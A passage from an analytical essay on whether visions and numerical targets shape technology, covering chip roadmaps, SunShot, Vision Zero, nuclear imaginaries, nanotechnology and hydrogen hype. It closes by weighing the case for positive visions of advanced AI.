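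The American chip industry published its first national roadmap in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies had joined. Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and universities listed how small chip features should be in each future year, and what every part of the factory would need to make those chips. They coloured a box red if nobody yet knew how to meet the requirement in mass production.

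The dates mattered because a new generation of chips needs new light sources, lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments at the same time. A company that develops a lens two years early has nobody to sell it to, and if the lens is two years late, chipmakers will have bought from a rival or changed their plans. Suppliers who trust the same date can each start work without contracts with all the others. This is the two-firm investment problem with hundreds of firms, and the roadmap raised each firm's confidence that the others would invest too.

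If each generation shrinks a chip's features to 0.7 of their previous width, each component takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the area, so about twice as many fit in the same space. A new generation every three years increases density by about 26% a year, while one every two years increases it by about 41%.

In the mid-1990s, the industry went from introducing a new generation of chip technology roughly every three years to introducing one every two years. The 1994 roadmap scheduled features of 130 nanometres for 2004, but the 2001 edition gave the date as 2001. The economist Dale Jorgenson linked the faster fall in computer prices after 1995 to the shorter cycle, and another economist, Kenneth Flamm, has argued that coordination through the roadmap helped to shorten it. But companies reached the target three years early, which suggests that they were racing each other as well as following the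 plan. When a target date is published, every company can see how fast its rivals mean to go, so a company that wants to lead has to go faster. Later work by Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel also attributed part of the change in chip prices to swings in Intel's profit margins.

Keeping up with Moore's law became very expensive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress did not simply follow a law of nature, since companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain the same pace. Their willingness to pay for this fits the idea that the pace had become a target, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the market for computers grew so quickly that each doubling was worth the money.

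A shared target date was not enough when one group of companies would bear the costs and another would get the savings. In 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced a goal of starting trial production on larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, in 2012. Chipmakers would have saved money on each chip, but suppliers would have had to redesign nearly all their machines and would then have sold fewer of them. Suppliers had already struggled to recover the cost of the previous change in wafer size, and the plan stalled. By contrast, the same three chipmakers bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, in 2012 and helped to pay for its research on extreme ultraviolet light. Chips made with it reached the mass market in 2019, more than ten years after the target dates in early roadmaps.

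The chip industry published its last roadmap of the old type in 2016, and a broader one replaced it. By then only a few companies could make the most advanced chips, and they could coordinate directly with their suppliers. The roadmap had been most useful when there were too many companies to coordinate this way.

### A dollar a watt

In February 2011, the US Department of Energy launched SunShot, which aimed to cut the cost of solar power by about 75% by 2020. For large solar plants, that meant about $1 per watt of capacity and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, without subsidies. The department announced in September 2017 that large plants had reached the goal three years early.

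Cheaper solar panels, or modules, account for about 60% of the fall in the cost of large American solar plants between 2010 and 2017. The cost of a plant fell from roughly $4.60 per watt to about $1, a drop of $3.60, according to the department's National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Modules fell from roughly $2.50 to about $0.35, a drop of $2.15. The United States did not set the price of modules, which trade on a world market and were mostly made in Chinese factories. German subsidies had created much of the early demand that let manufacturers expand, and Chinese governments and banks had helped to finance the factories. SunShot paid for some research on solar cells, but the world price would probably have fallen almost as far without it.

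That leaves about $1.45 per watt for everything else, including inverters, frames, labour, land and profit. Some of these costs also fell worldwide. Better panels produce more power from the same area, so they need fewer frames and less labour per watt. The programme can account for at most part of the remaining 40%.

Any large effect of SunShot itself should be easiest to see in household systems, because they have many local costs, such as permits, inspections and finding customers. SunShot gave grants to reduce these "soft costs". But in 2012, household systems cost about $5.29 per watt in the United States and $2.59 in Germany, although both countries bought modules from the same world market. By 2017, American household solar power cost about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a 2020 goal of 10. The systems that met SunShot's goal early were those whose costs American officials controlled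 least.

The department set a goal for the price of solar power, but the price moved mostly for reasons outside the programme. The money may still have been well spent, because research can lower costs years later and a target can help officials choose between projects. A better measure of SunShot's effect would compare the costs it worked on with the same costs in Germany or Australia.

### Zero deaths on Swedish roads

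In October 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. Vision Zero assumes that people will make mistakes and makes those who design roads and vehicles responsible for ensuring that the mistakes do not kill them, whereas traditional road safety concentrated on careless drivers. The road administration was responsible for the goal, which had interim targets.

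Sweden missed its first target badly. It aimed to halve road deaths between 1996 and 2007, to about 270, but 471 people died in 2007. The table compares road deaths in Sweden with those in other rich European countries, and stops at 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

| Country | Deaths in 1997 | Change by 2007 | Change by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 541 | −13% | −59% |
| Norway | 303 | −23% | −64% |
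| Denmark | 489 | −17% | −59% |
| Finland | 438 | −13% | −52% |
| Great Britain | 3,599 | −18% | −51% |
| Germany | 8,549 | −42% | −64% |
| France | 8,444 | −45% | −62% |
| Switzerland | 587 | −35% | −68% |

Sweden's Vision Zero produced no visible advantage in its first ten years. Over 22 years, Sweden did better than Finland and Great Britain, about the same as Denmark, and slightly worse than the other countries compared. Great Britain is a fairer comparison than Germany or France, which had much higher death rates in 1997 and could copy measures that Sweden already used. Sweden and Great Britain started with almost the same rate, a little over six road deaths per 100,000 people, and by 2019 the rate was about 2.1 in Sweden and 2.7 in Great Britain. Norway adopted a similar vision a few years after Sweden. Switzerland considered one but chose a more conventional programme, and its deaths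 fell the most.

Vision Zero's clearest achievement is the redesign of wide rural roads in Sweden, which engineers rebuilt with three lanes and a cable barrier down the middle. The third lane alternates between the two directions so that drivers can overtake. Deaths on these roads fell by about three-quarters or more, because the barrier prevents head-on crashes. Many engineers had doubts about putting cables so close to traffic, and a policy that ranked lives above convenience gave supporters of the barriers a strong argument. Engineers could have proposed the barriers without the vision, but it plausibly steered the design, even though the national figures are too crude to show its effect.

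Sweden met its next target of at most 220 road deaths in 2020, recording 204 in that pandemic year. It has since set a limit of about 133 for 2030, but deaths have stayed above 200.

American cities adopted the name Vision Zero more readily than the road redesigns behind it. San Francisco promised in 2014 to end traffic deaths by 2024. It recorded 31 deaths in 2014 and more than 40 in 2024. Deaths rose across the United States over the same period, so the pledge may still have prevented some, but the city rebuilt far fewer of its streets than the goal required.

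### Climate targets with and without a comparison

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set some of the first binding climate targets, but only for rich countries. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries that had accepted targets with those that had not, allowing for other differences between them. In 2012, they reported that the targets had reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%. But those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, had not changed. The targets counted only domestic emissions, and countries partly met them by importing more. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and left the treaty without penalty.

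Company targets are harder to judge because companies volunteer for them. A company that already plans to close its coal boilers has little to lose by promising lower emissions. *Firm Commitments*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk, found that companies that committed to cuts later reduced their emissions. But companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit, so the effect on total emissions was small.

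Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez (2024) compared European banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks reduced lending to the most polluting industries they had targeted, but the other banks reduced it about as much. The committed banks' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets. The commitments did improve the banks' environmental ratings. The main international alliance of banks with net-zero commitments closed in October 2025, after many of its largest members had left.

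A 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 61% met their targets, 9% failed, and 31% stopped mentioning them. The 61% is weak evidence that the targets worked, because the study has no comparison group and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in the final year. The 31% is more informative, because it suggests that hardly anyone outside the companies was checking, even though the targets had numbers and dates. Companies got better press coverage and higher environmental scores when they announced targets, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors, journalists or rating agencies when they missed them.

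## Case histories of technological visions, including the failures

Sociologists and historians study how a technological vision spread, and who changed it on the way, by following it through decades of speeches, budgets, laws and interviews. Checking whether people met a numerical target doesn't show this. These researchers usually choose technologies that became famous, though, so their histories can't show how often visions succeed.

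Suppose 1,000 groups each propose a new technology, 900 of them publish an inspiring vision of it, and 5% of the proposals succeed, with or without a vision. A historian who studies only the 50 successes will find that 45 of them, or 90%, began with a vision, even though the visions made no difference. To notice this, the historian would also have to study the 855 groups whose visions failed and the 100 groups that never published one. Few historians have made this comparison. Nikoleris (2018), in *On the Role of Envisioned Futures in Sustainability Transitions*, notes that researchers still don't agree on whether images of the future coordinate what people do.

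### Two countries and the atom

The idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a good future that a country's institutions share, comes from a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Drawing on speeches, laws, court rulings, official reports and newspapers, *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) argues that the American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and had to be contained. South Korea's leaders instead promoted "atoms for development". President Park Chung Hee linked science to economic growth in speeches in the 1960s, and his 1972 constitution included a clause on promoting science and technology for the sake of the economy.

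The difference between the two countries' accident laws fits this account. In the United States, about $10 billion was available to compensate victims. South Korea limited liability to 3 billion won in 1975, then worth $6.2 million, and by 2001 had raised the limit only to 50 billion won, roughly $40 million.

Jasanoff and Kim argue that the American and South Korean imaginaries supported very different responses to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, to Chernobyl, and to anti-nuclear protest. American utilities eventually cancelled almost every reactor they ordered after 1973, whereas South Korea opened its first commercial reactor in 1978 and now has more than two dozen, which produce about a third of its electricity.

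But Three Mile Island can't explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because orders had collapsed several years earlier, when growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. South Korea had hardly any fuel of its own, fast-growing demand and a single state-owned utility. Until the late 1980s, it also had authoritarian governments that could override opponents. The countries differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the imaginary contributed. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, planned to add Germany, but a third country with its own history would not have solved this problem.

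Following one country over time is a better test, because its geography and resources stay the same. In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, announced that the country would gradually give up nuclear power. A panel of 471 citizens then voted to finish two reactors under construction, but also said that the country should rely less on nuclear power. The next president dropped the phase-out in 2022. So after four decades of "atoms for development", a change of president was enough to reverse the policy for five years, although the reactors kept running.

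Ministries can also follow a national vision for decades without persuading the people who live near the facilities it requires. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares what nuclear experts, environmental campaigners and residents said about a plan to store nuclear waste in Buan, a rural town, between 2003 and 2005. The study concludes that nuclear policy had marginalized the residents' own visions of a good society. According to Jasanoff and Kim, the government offered the region that took the waste $300 million plus $8.5 million a year, which suggests that it no longer expected the vision alone to persuade people.

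### Interactive computing: the essay and the budget

In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", an essay about people and computers thinking through problems together. At the time, most computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited hours for the result. Two years later, he became the first head of computing research at ARPA, a Pentagon research agency, with a budget of roughly $10 million a year.

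Much of that money went to time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. ARPA paid for a large project at MIT and for groups at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere. Licklider left in 1964, but his successors had similar aims, and in 1969 the agency began connecting its researchers' computers in a network that grew into the internet.

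The idea of time-sharing predated Licklider's essay. John McCarthy proposed it at MIT in 1959, and engineers there demonstrated a system in 1961, before Licklider had any money to give them. Air-defence operators, whose work Licklider knew well, had been using screens and light guns since the 1950s. Time-sharing would almost certainly have spread without the essay, though perhaps more slowly.

There is better evidence that Licklider's views changed how ARPA spent its budget. The Pentagon had hired him to run research on military command and on human behaviour. One of the contractors he inherited, the System Development Corporation, was using a large surplus military computer to study command and control, and he pressed it to build a time-sharing system instead. A director who preferred punched cards could have spent the same money differently. The vision therefore steered research through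 the person who held it, as with the Ford-MITRE energy study.

Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, who wrote the main history of the office, relied heavily on its records and on interviews with the people who ran it. Those people are likely to remember the office as having had a clear purpose. Other historians think that hopeful visions hid what the machines were for. In *The Futures Circle*, Mehnert (2024) summarises Richard Barbrook's argument that, from the 1950s on, people imagined computers becoming conscious while engineers were using them to build weapon systems.

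In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Douglas Engelbart wrote a long report setting out his vision of using computers to "augment" human intellect, and then had to persuade others to pay for the work. Licklider was among the first to fund it, and Robert Taylor supported him too, first at NASA and later at ARPA. In December 1968, Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco a mouse, on-screen editing, linked documents and a screen shared with a colleague many miles away. In the 1970s, ARPA's support ended and the institute sold his laboratory's system to a company.

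By then, several of Engelbart's staff had moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Taylor was now a manager. There, and later at Apple, engineers kept the mouse but largely dropped its original purpose. Engelbart had wanted teams of trained experts to work together on the world's hardest problems, using the mouse in one hand and a five-key device in the other. Xerox and Apple wanted a machine that one person could use with hardly any training. Whether Engelbart's vision came true depends on whether one judges it by the device or by its aim.

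Ted Nelson's Xanadu project shows that a vision with money behind it can still fail. Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, planned a worldwide system of linked documents. Xanadu received considerable capital from the software entrepreneur John Walker in the late 1980s (McCray 2012, *California Dreamin'*), but it never became a widely used product. At about the same time, Tim Berners-Lee built the much simpler World Wide Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. His 1989 proposal credited Nelson with the word "hypertext", so he knew at least something of Nelson's work, but he left out much of what Nelson thought essential, such as automatic payments to authors.

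### Hellige's critique of guiding images

The Berlin theory of guiding images predicts that such visions should matter most in new fields like computing. The German historian Hans Dieter Hellige edited a collection of essays that tested this, and he is sceptical in his introduction, *Einführung in den Band* (Hellige, 1996). He writes that after ten years, researchers still had little empirical evidence on guiding images and had mostly studied mechanical things like engines, cars and typewriters. He also thinks slogans such as "the paperless office" are usually far too general to guide engineers.

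Hellige's own essay follows the development of time-sharing. Its developers started with narrow goals but kept adding uses until they were promising much more than the technology could deliver. They also disagreed about what was feasible and desirable, even within single research groups, so rival images multiplied. Hellige concludes that companies and governments can't steer a complex technology by announcing an image, as managers hope to do with a corporate vision. In his view, the main difficulty is choosing goals that can be achieved together and translating them into consistent design criteria, rather than motivating engineers.

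August Tepper's essay in the collection traces the personal computer to Engelbart and to Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined a desk that stored and linked documents. Tepper argues that such images led to machines only once the technical, social and cultural conditions were right, including an American counterculture that wanted small computers for individuals. He also calls the Berlin theory circular, because its proponents inferred what images do from what they assumed different kinds of experts would need to coordinate.

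Jeanette Hofmann comes closer to a comparison, because the technology she studied was much the same in two countries. In the United States, scientists developed text editors as personal tools for writing. West German firms introduced machines that assembled letters from standard blocks of text, to make commercial typing more efficient. Different ideas of what word processing was for went with different products, as the Berlin theory would predict. But Hofmann thinks the ideas came from users' problems. She concludes that such images are no use for deliberately steering technology, although they can show designers choices they had overlooked.

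### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, draw on stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The budget was about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). The researchers bet on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and on machines with many processors working at once.

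By 1992, the project's researchers had built working machines with hundreds of processors. But the machines could not converse as promised, and companies hardly used them, partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. The ministry gave the software away. Some participants later defended the project for training a generation of Japanese computer scientists. That is plausible, though nobody can say how many would have trained anyway.

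The vision prompted more spending abroad than in Japan. In 1983, ARPA, by then called DARPA, started Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain announced a £350 million computing programme. Advocates of both cited the Japanese project. They had other reasons too. Japanese firms were already beating Western ones in cars and memory chips, and American officers wanted smarter weapons. Even so, the announcement of a future computer evidently helped officials in other countries win budgets, whether or not anyone could build it.

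### How nanotechnology changed hands

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, spent the 1980s promoting "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. He described them for the general public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The historian W. Patrick McCray, who tells this story at length in *The Visioneers*, calls people like Drexler "visioneers" because they combine a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering studies.

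Drexler had started out as an assistant to another visioneer, the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who in the 1970s designed colonies floating in space. O'Neill estimated that the first one would cost about $30 billion. By 1980, American pro-space groups claimed some 40,000 members. Nobody built a colony, but the movement supplied many of the first members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. Judging O'Neill's vision only by whether people now live in space would miss this effect.

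*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces how nanotechnology became a national programme, using congressional hearings, official reports, speeches and press coverage. Drexler brought the idea to politicians' attention and testified to a Senate hearing led by Al Gore in 1992. Many scientists thought his ideas were closer to science fiction than science. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, set out to promote a more realistic programme. He organised a workshop in 1997 and led the group of officials that planned what became the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In March 1999 he presented the plan to two of President Clinton's advisers and asked for about $500 million.

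By then, the advocates were borrowing from the visions they had set out to replace. Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, told Congress in 1998 about manufactured objects that would repair themselves, an image McCray traces directly to Drexler. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, told a House committee in 1999 that a "golden new era" was about to begin. In January 2000, Clinton proposed raising federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to $495 million, according to Lane and Kalil (2005), the two advisers Roco had briefed. Congress approved $465 million, a rise of 72%. By 2004, federal agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year.

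Little if any of it went to Drexler's idea. The New Atlantis, a magazine, reported that federal research money had not paid for his kind of nanotechnology, or even for the basic exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. The official definition covered work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, which includes a good deal of chemistry, materials science and electronics. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that this allowed specialists to "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique". (In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested building things on a tiny scale.)

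The looser definition also made the promises easier to keep. Advocates had forecast a $1 trillion nanotechnology market by 2015. Lux Research, a consultancy, later counted more than that by 2014, but its total included the full value of goods, such as phones, that contain nanoscale parts.

Drexler's vision also included a danger that the people who had taken it up did not want. In April 2000, while Congress was considering the initiative, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating nanomachines might destroy whole ecosystems. McCray found no direct evidence that the warning affected the debate in Congress, but it gave people who depended on the funding a good reason to avoid being associated with assemblers. Drexler's organisation, later renamed the Foresight Nanotech Institute, says that Smalley feared for the funding.

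The institute also claims that Drexler's vision helped to launch the spending. It probably did, but it is hard to say how much. Japan's trade ministry had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and American politicians feared falling behind. Physicists and chemists wanted to make up for years of stagnant budgets, and chip companies lobbied for the initiative. Researchers at IBM had already moved single atoms without Drexler's help. McCray still thinks that utopian predictions motivated lawmakers more than the other arguments did. His evidence is mostly advocates' public statements, which show what they expected to persuade Congress but not necessarily what persuaded it.

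Drexler's aims would have needed supporters inside the funding agencies. Roco and his colleagues already worked there, so they could use the name "nanotechnology" and the excitement around it while deciding what the research would be.

### Hydrogen: three waves of promises

Promoters have put forward similar visions of a "hydrogen economy" in three periods. Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer (2025), in *Imagining a hydrogen economy*, counted publications that mention the phrase and closely read four influential texts from the early 1970s. In the 1970s, promoters wanted hydrogen to carry energy from remote nuclear power stations to cities. From the mid-1990s, they mainly wanted it to power clean cars. Since the late 2010s, they have wanted it to store wind and solar power and replace fossil fuels in heavy industry and transport. The phrase has lasted fifty years partly because each generation has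 applied it to a different problem.

The researchers want the current wave to succeed, and they draw lessons for it from the earlier ones. But publications can only show that interest rose and fell. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, also measured money and prototypes. They define hype as a period when press coverage of a technology increases and becomes more positive. For hydrogen cars in the United States, the second wave went like this:

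- In 1999, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors said that they would each have hydrogen vehicles on sale by 2004. Carmakers presented about 15 prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003.
- In January 2003, President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research, in a speech that *The Hype About Hydrogen* quotes.
- Annual funding from the Department of Energy rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007.
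- In 2009, the energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that hydrogen cars were unlikely to reach the mass market within 20 years. By 2013, funding had fallen to less than a third of its 2007 level, and almost no hydrogen cars had reached the market.

Carmakers' hydrogen prototypes came before the most enthusiastic press coverage, so newspapers did not start the hype. *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype* (Bakker, 2010) examined these prototypes and the industry's accompanying statements. Carmakers had a plausible motive for promoting hydrogen, because promising hydrogen cars later made it easier to avoid selling battery cars in the meantime. A 1990 California rule would have required 2% of each carmaker's sales there to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, which in practice meant battery cars. The industry got the rule relaxed and delayed in 1996, and in 2003 California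 let companies comply partly with fuel-cell vehicles.

The promises about hydrogen cars may have reduced support for battery cars. Federal funding for plug-in cars halved between 1995 and 2003, and hydrogen funding was growing by the end of that period. Laptop and phone makers kept improving batteries, so any delay to battery cars may have been small. Melton and colleagues don't conclude whether hype helps or harms on balance. Bakker's thesis, *Competing expectations*, is clearer that hype harmed hydrogen itself, and mostly blames the car's later poor reputation on overpromising by its supporters.

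In *The role of overpromising in system change*, Dignum compares the 1970s with the years around 2000 and describes how promises about a technology escalate. As in van Lente's cycle of promises and requirements, people who accept a vision then have to act on it. Some commit themselves to expectations that nobody can meet, and when those expectations fail, the disappointment affects the whole field.

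Hydrogen cars eventually went on sale, in small numbers. Worldwide sales of fuel-cell vehicles peaked at 20,704 in 2022 and fell to 12,866 in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Hydrogen Vehicle Sales Down 11.2% Year-on-Year in Q1* (2025). They rose to 16,011 in 2025, according to SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026), but that is still fewer than one in 5,000 new vehicles.

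Toyota sold 212 of its Mirai hydrogen cars in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sechnev (2026), in *Toyota Mirai нового модельного года*. The US mainland has 37 public hydrogen stations, all in California, about half as many as a year earlier. Owners sued Toyota in late 2025 because the network had not grown. Cars and stations depend on each other, as in the two-firm example, so the closures will probably reduce sales further. Toyota is keeping the Mirai on sale partly to collect data for commercial uses of fuel cells, according to Heptinstall (2026), in *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?*, so the car now helps test another version of the hydrogen vision.

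### Lists that include the failures

Melton and colleagues also come closest to choosing their cases without regard to the outcome. They covered six alternatives to ordinary petrol cars between 1980 and 2013: methanol, natural gas, plug-in electric cars, hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels. For each, they counted articles in the *New York Times* and judged whether statements in them were positive or negative. Attention moved from one alternative to the next, and three American presidents set goals that the country missed. George H. W. Bush proposed rules that would have required 500,000 methanol vehicles by 1996, George W. Bush wanted advanced ethanol to be competitive by 2012, and Barack Obama wanted a million electric vehicles by 2015.

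By 2014, none of the six technologies on the list had clearly succeeded. Only hybrids, with 3% of the American market, and cars that can run on ethanol, with 12%, had made much progress, and owners of the ethanol cars mostly filled them with petrol. But by 2025, plug-in cars made up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide. A researcher judging the list in 2000, a year after the big carmakers stopped presenting electric prototypes, would have counted the electric car as a failure. The list also leaves out technologies that never attracted press coverage, and it can't show whether electric cars needed either of their two periods of hype.

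Larger lists suggest that the familiar story of hype, disappointment and eventual success is uncommon. Since the 1990s, the consultancy Gartner has published charts that place new technologies on such a curve, choosing the technologies before anyone knew their outcomes. In 2024, *The Economist* used these charts to estimate that perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through the whole sequence. About six in ten of those that fell into disappointment never recovered. These figures describe technologies that consultants thought worth watching, not visions, so they don't give a success rate for visions. But they are a reason not to tell disappointed supporters that a slump is a normal stage on the way to success.

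In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that reviewers judged fewer than half of them to have arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Kahn and Wiener were forecasting these innovations, not trying to bring them about, yet their predictions for computers did far better than the rest. Licklider and Engelbart were writing about machines that were about to become thousands of times cheaper, so cheaper hardware probably explains some of the success credited to their visions.

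## The case for and against positive visions in AI strategy

Lovins wanted solar power and Drexler wanted assemblers, and neither could count on getting them. People who call for a positive vision of AI mostly expect very capable AI to arrive whatever anyone writes. They hope to influence how quickly it comes, what companies build, who controls it and how people live afterwards. On that view, a world without such visions would still have powerful AI, but nobody would have worked out in advance what they wanted from it.

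### Who wants a vision, and what they have offered

In March 2025, William MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI companies were heading towards a future that was "just a void". He said that even as a moral philosopher, he had no idea what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

MacAskill gave a partial answer in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works. He thinks the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything, will be too big and too fast a change for people to muddle through. Without a "north star", he thinks, they will get whatever commercial and geopolitical competition produces. But he doesn't want a utopia, because past utopias tend to horrify later generations and ours probably would too. He also rejects "protopianism", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for solving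 the most urgent problems one at a time, as insufficient. He argues that many huge problems will arrive together and people will need some way to rank them.

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia. He thinks a society can prepare for the future without knowing exactly what it wants, just as a teenager who has no career in mind can get a good education to keep options open. He borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests some for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional and leaves the concrete picture to later essays. So far, viatopia is a set of criteria, like Waterloo's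 "Vision Principles", rather than a plan like Haussmann's.

In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a much fuller picture in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes the five to ten years after AI becomes "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields and companies can run millions of copies of it. He thinks AI could make the most important discoveries in biology come ten times as fast, defeat most diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty. He is less sure about peace and democracy. He is vaguest about how people would earn a living once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, and suspects that nobody has yet imagined the answer well.

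Others want a vision that doesn't come from AI companies. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, joined AI researchers in urging governments to "build a more positive vision". Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, call on researchers to block harm, but also to lead reform and advance the public good. The most organised attempt at such a vision is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed.

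A 2026 survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, sorts such visions into five clusters. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI advanced enough to reshape the whole economy. The clusters overlap, and one future could combine several.

| Cluster | The good future | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI makes people so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Power stays spread out, and defence is cheaper than attack |
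| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave, even against far more capable AIs |
| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | Society keeps its options open and reflects before making permanent choices | Waiting costs less than choosing wrongly |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity keeps a limited share of the universe and its AI successors get the rest | Humans have something to bargain with, or the AIs choose to offer a deal |
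| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more, and helps bring it about | AI can do this without distorting what people want |

The survey's main criticism is that these visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe a stable world but skip the period in which AI is improving quickly, institutions for cooperation are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. Choices made in that period will largely determine which future people get. The Dutch backcasters at least tried to work backwards from their visions.

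One exception is AI Pathways, a project from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found. *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces the project, which describes two futures up to 2035, one built around AI as a tool and the other around technologies that favour defence. It includes timelines, enabling conditions and forecasting questions about the milestones. The project presents the futures as starting points for criticism and endorses neither, so they are partly exploratory scenarios.

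### Choosing what to do

The survey gives three reasons for work on positive visions: a vision helps people work backwards to useful decisions, avoiding disaster isn't enough to bring about a very good future, and some people need something to hope for. Amodei adds that a vision could unite people who are quarrelling. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

The second reason is partly that improving the future could add more value than ensuring survival. MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, treats the two as complements. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the best possible value. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best possible value. Raising the 10% to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

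The 10% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out how hard either job is. If a year's work can close a hundredth of the survival gap but only a ten-thousandth of the other gap, work on survival is still the better choice. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill regards uncertainty about whether anyone can improve the future in this way as "the strongest argument" against his view. Even if people can, describing a good future may not be the way to do it.

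A vision is useful for choosing actions only if people who hold it would choose differently from people who don't. MacAskill's own example of a hard choice is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security. But his list of primary goods includes both abundance and very low risk of catastrophe, with no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. The list does favour caution, because a society can get rich later but can't reverse its extinction, but so would someone who ranked problems by severity.

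The vision does make more difference to less obvious priorities. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests preventing autocracy after AGI and delaying events that would commit civilisation to one path. His series also covers the rights of AIs and the governance of space, which few people solving urgent problems one at a time would rank highly. He offers these as ideas that still need research.

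The survey also found that building better tools for reasoning, forecasting and negotiation looks valuable under nearly every vision. This weakens the case for choosing between visions, since a funder could support these tools without deciding what the good future is. People's preferred visions also depend heavily, according to the survey, on a few prior beliefs, including which dangers worry them most and whether attack will be easier than defence. Settling those questions might improve decisions more than debating the visions.

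Researchers could cheaply test whether positive visions affect funding decisions. They could ask grant-makers to rank the same thirty proposals after reading an account of viatopia, a list of the worst risks, or nothing, and then compare the rankings. Finding out whether any changes led to better decisions would take much longer.

### Hope as a motive

Amodei writes that fear is not enough of a motive and that "we need hope as well". The survey makes the milder claim that thinking too much about catastrophe paralyses some people.

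The climate experiments only weakly support the case for positive visions, because imagining a solved problem did no better than thinking about the problem as it stood. The Sci-Fi city, which seemed to leave ordinary people nothing to do, is a more worrying precedent for Amodei's essay, in which AI does most of the laboratory work. Amodei says many brave people will have to struggle for this future, but he tells readers much more about what the AI will do than about what they should do.

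The effect of a vision also depends on whom it motivates and what it motivates them to do. The same essay could persuade one engineer to work on safety and another to build more powerful models faster. A useful study would randomly assign people who might work on AI to read either a hopeful account or a good warning, then follow their careers for several years, since asking them how inspired they felt would show very little.

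### Getting rivals to cooperate

Amodei thinks people need some outcome in which everyone is better off "to rise above their squabbles". That works if each side already wants to cooperate and doubts only whether the other will, as in the example of the two hydrogen firms. AI developers may not be in that position.

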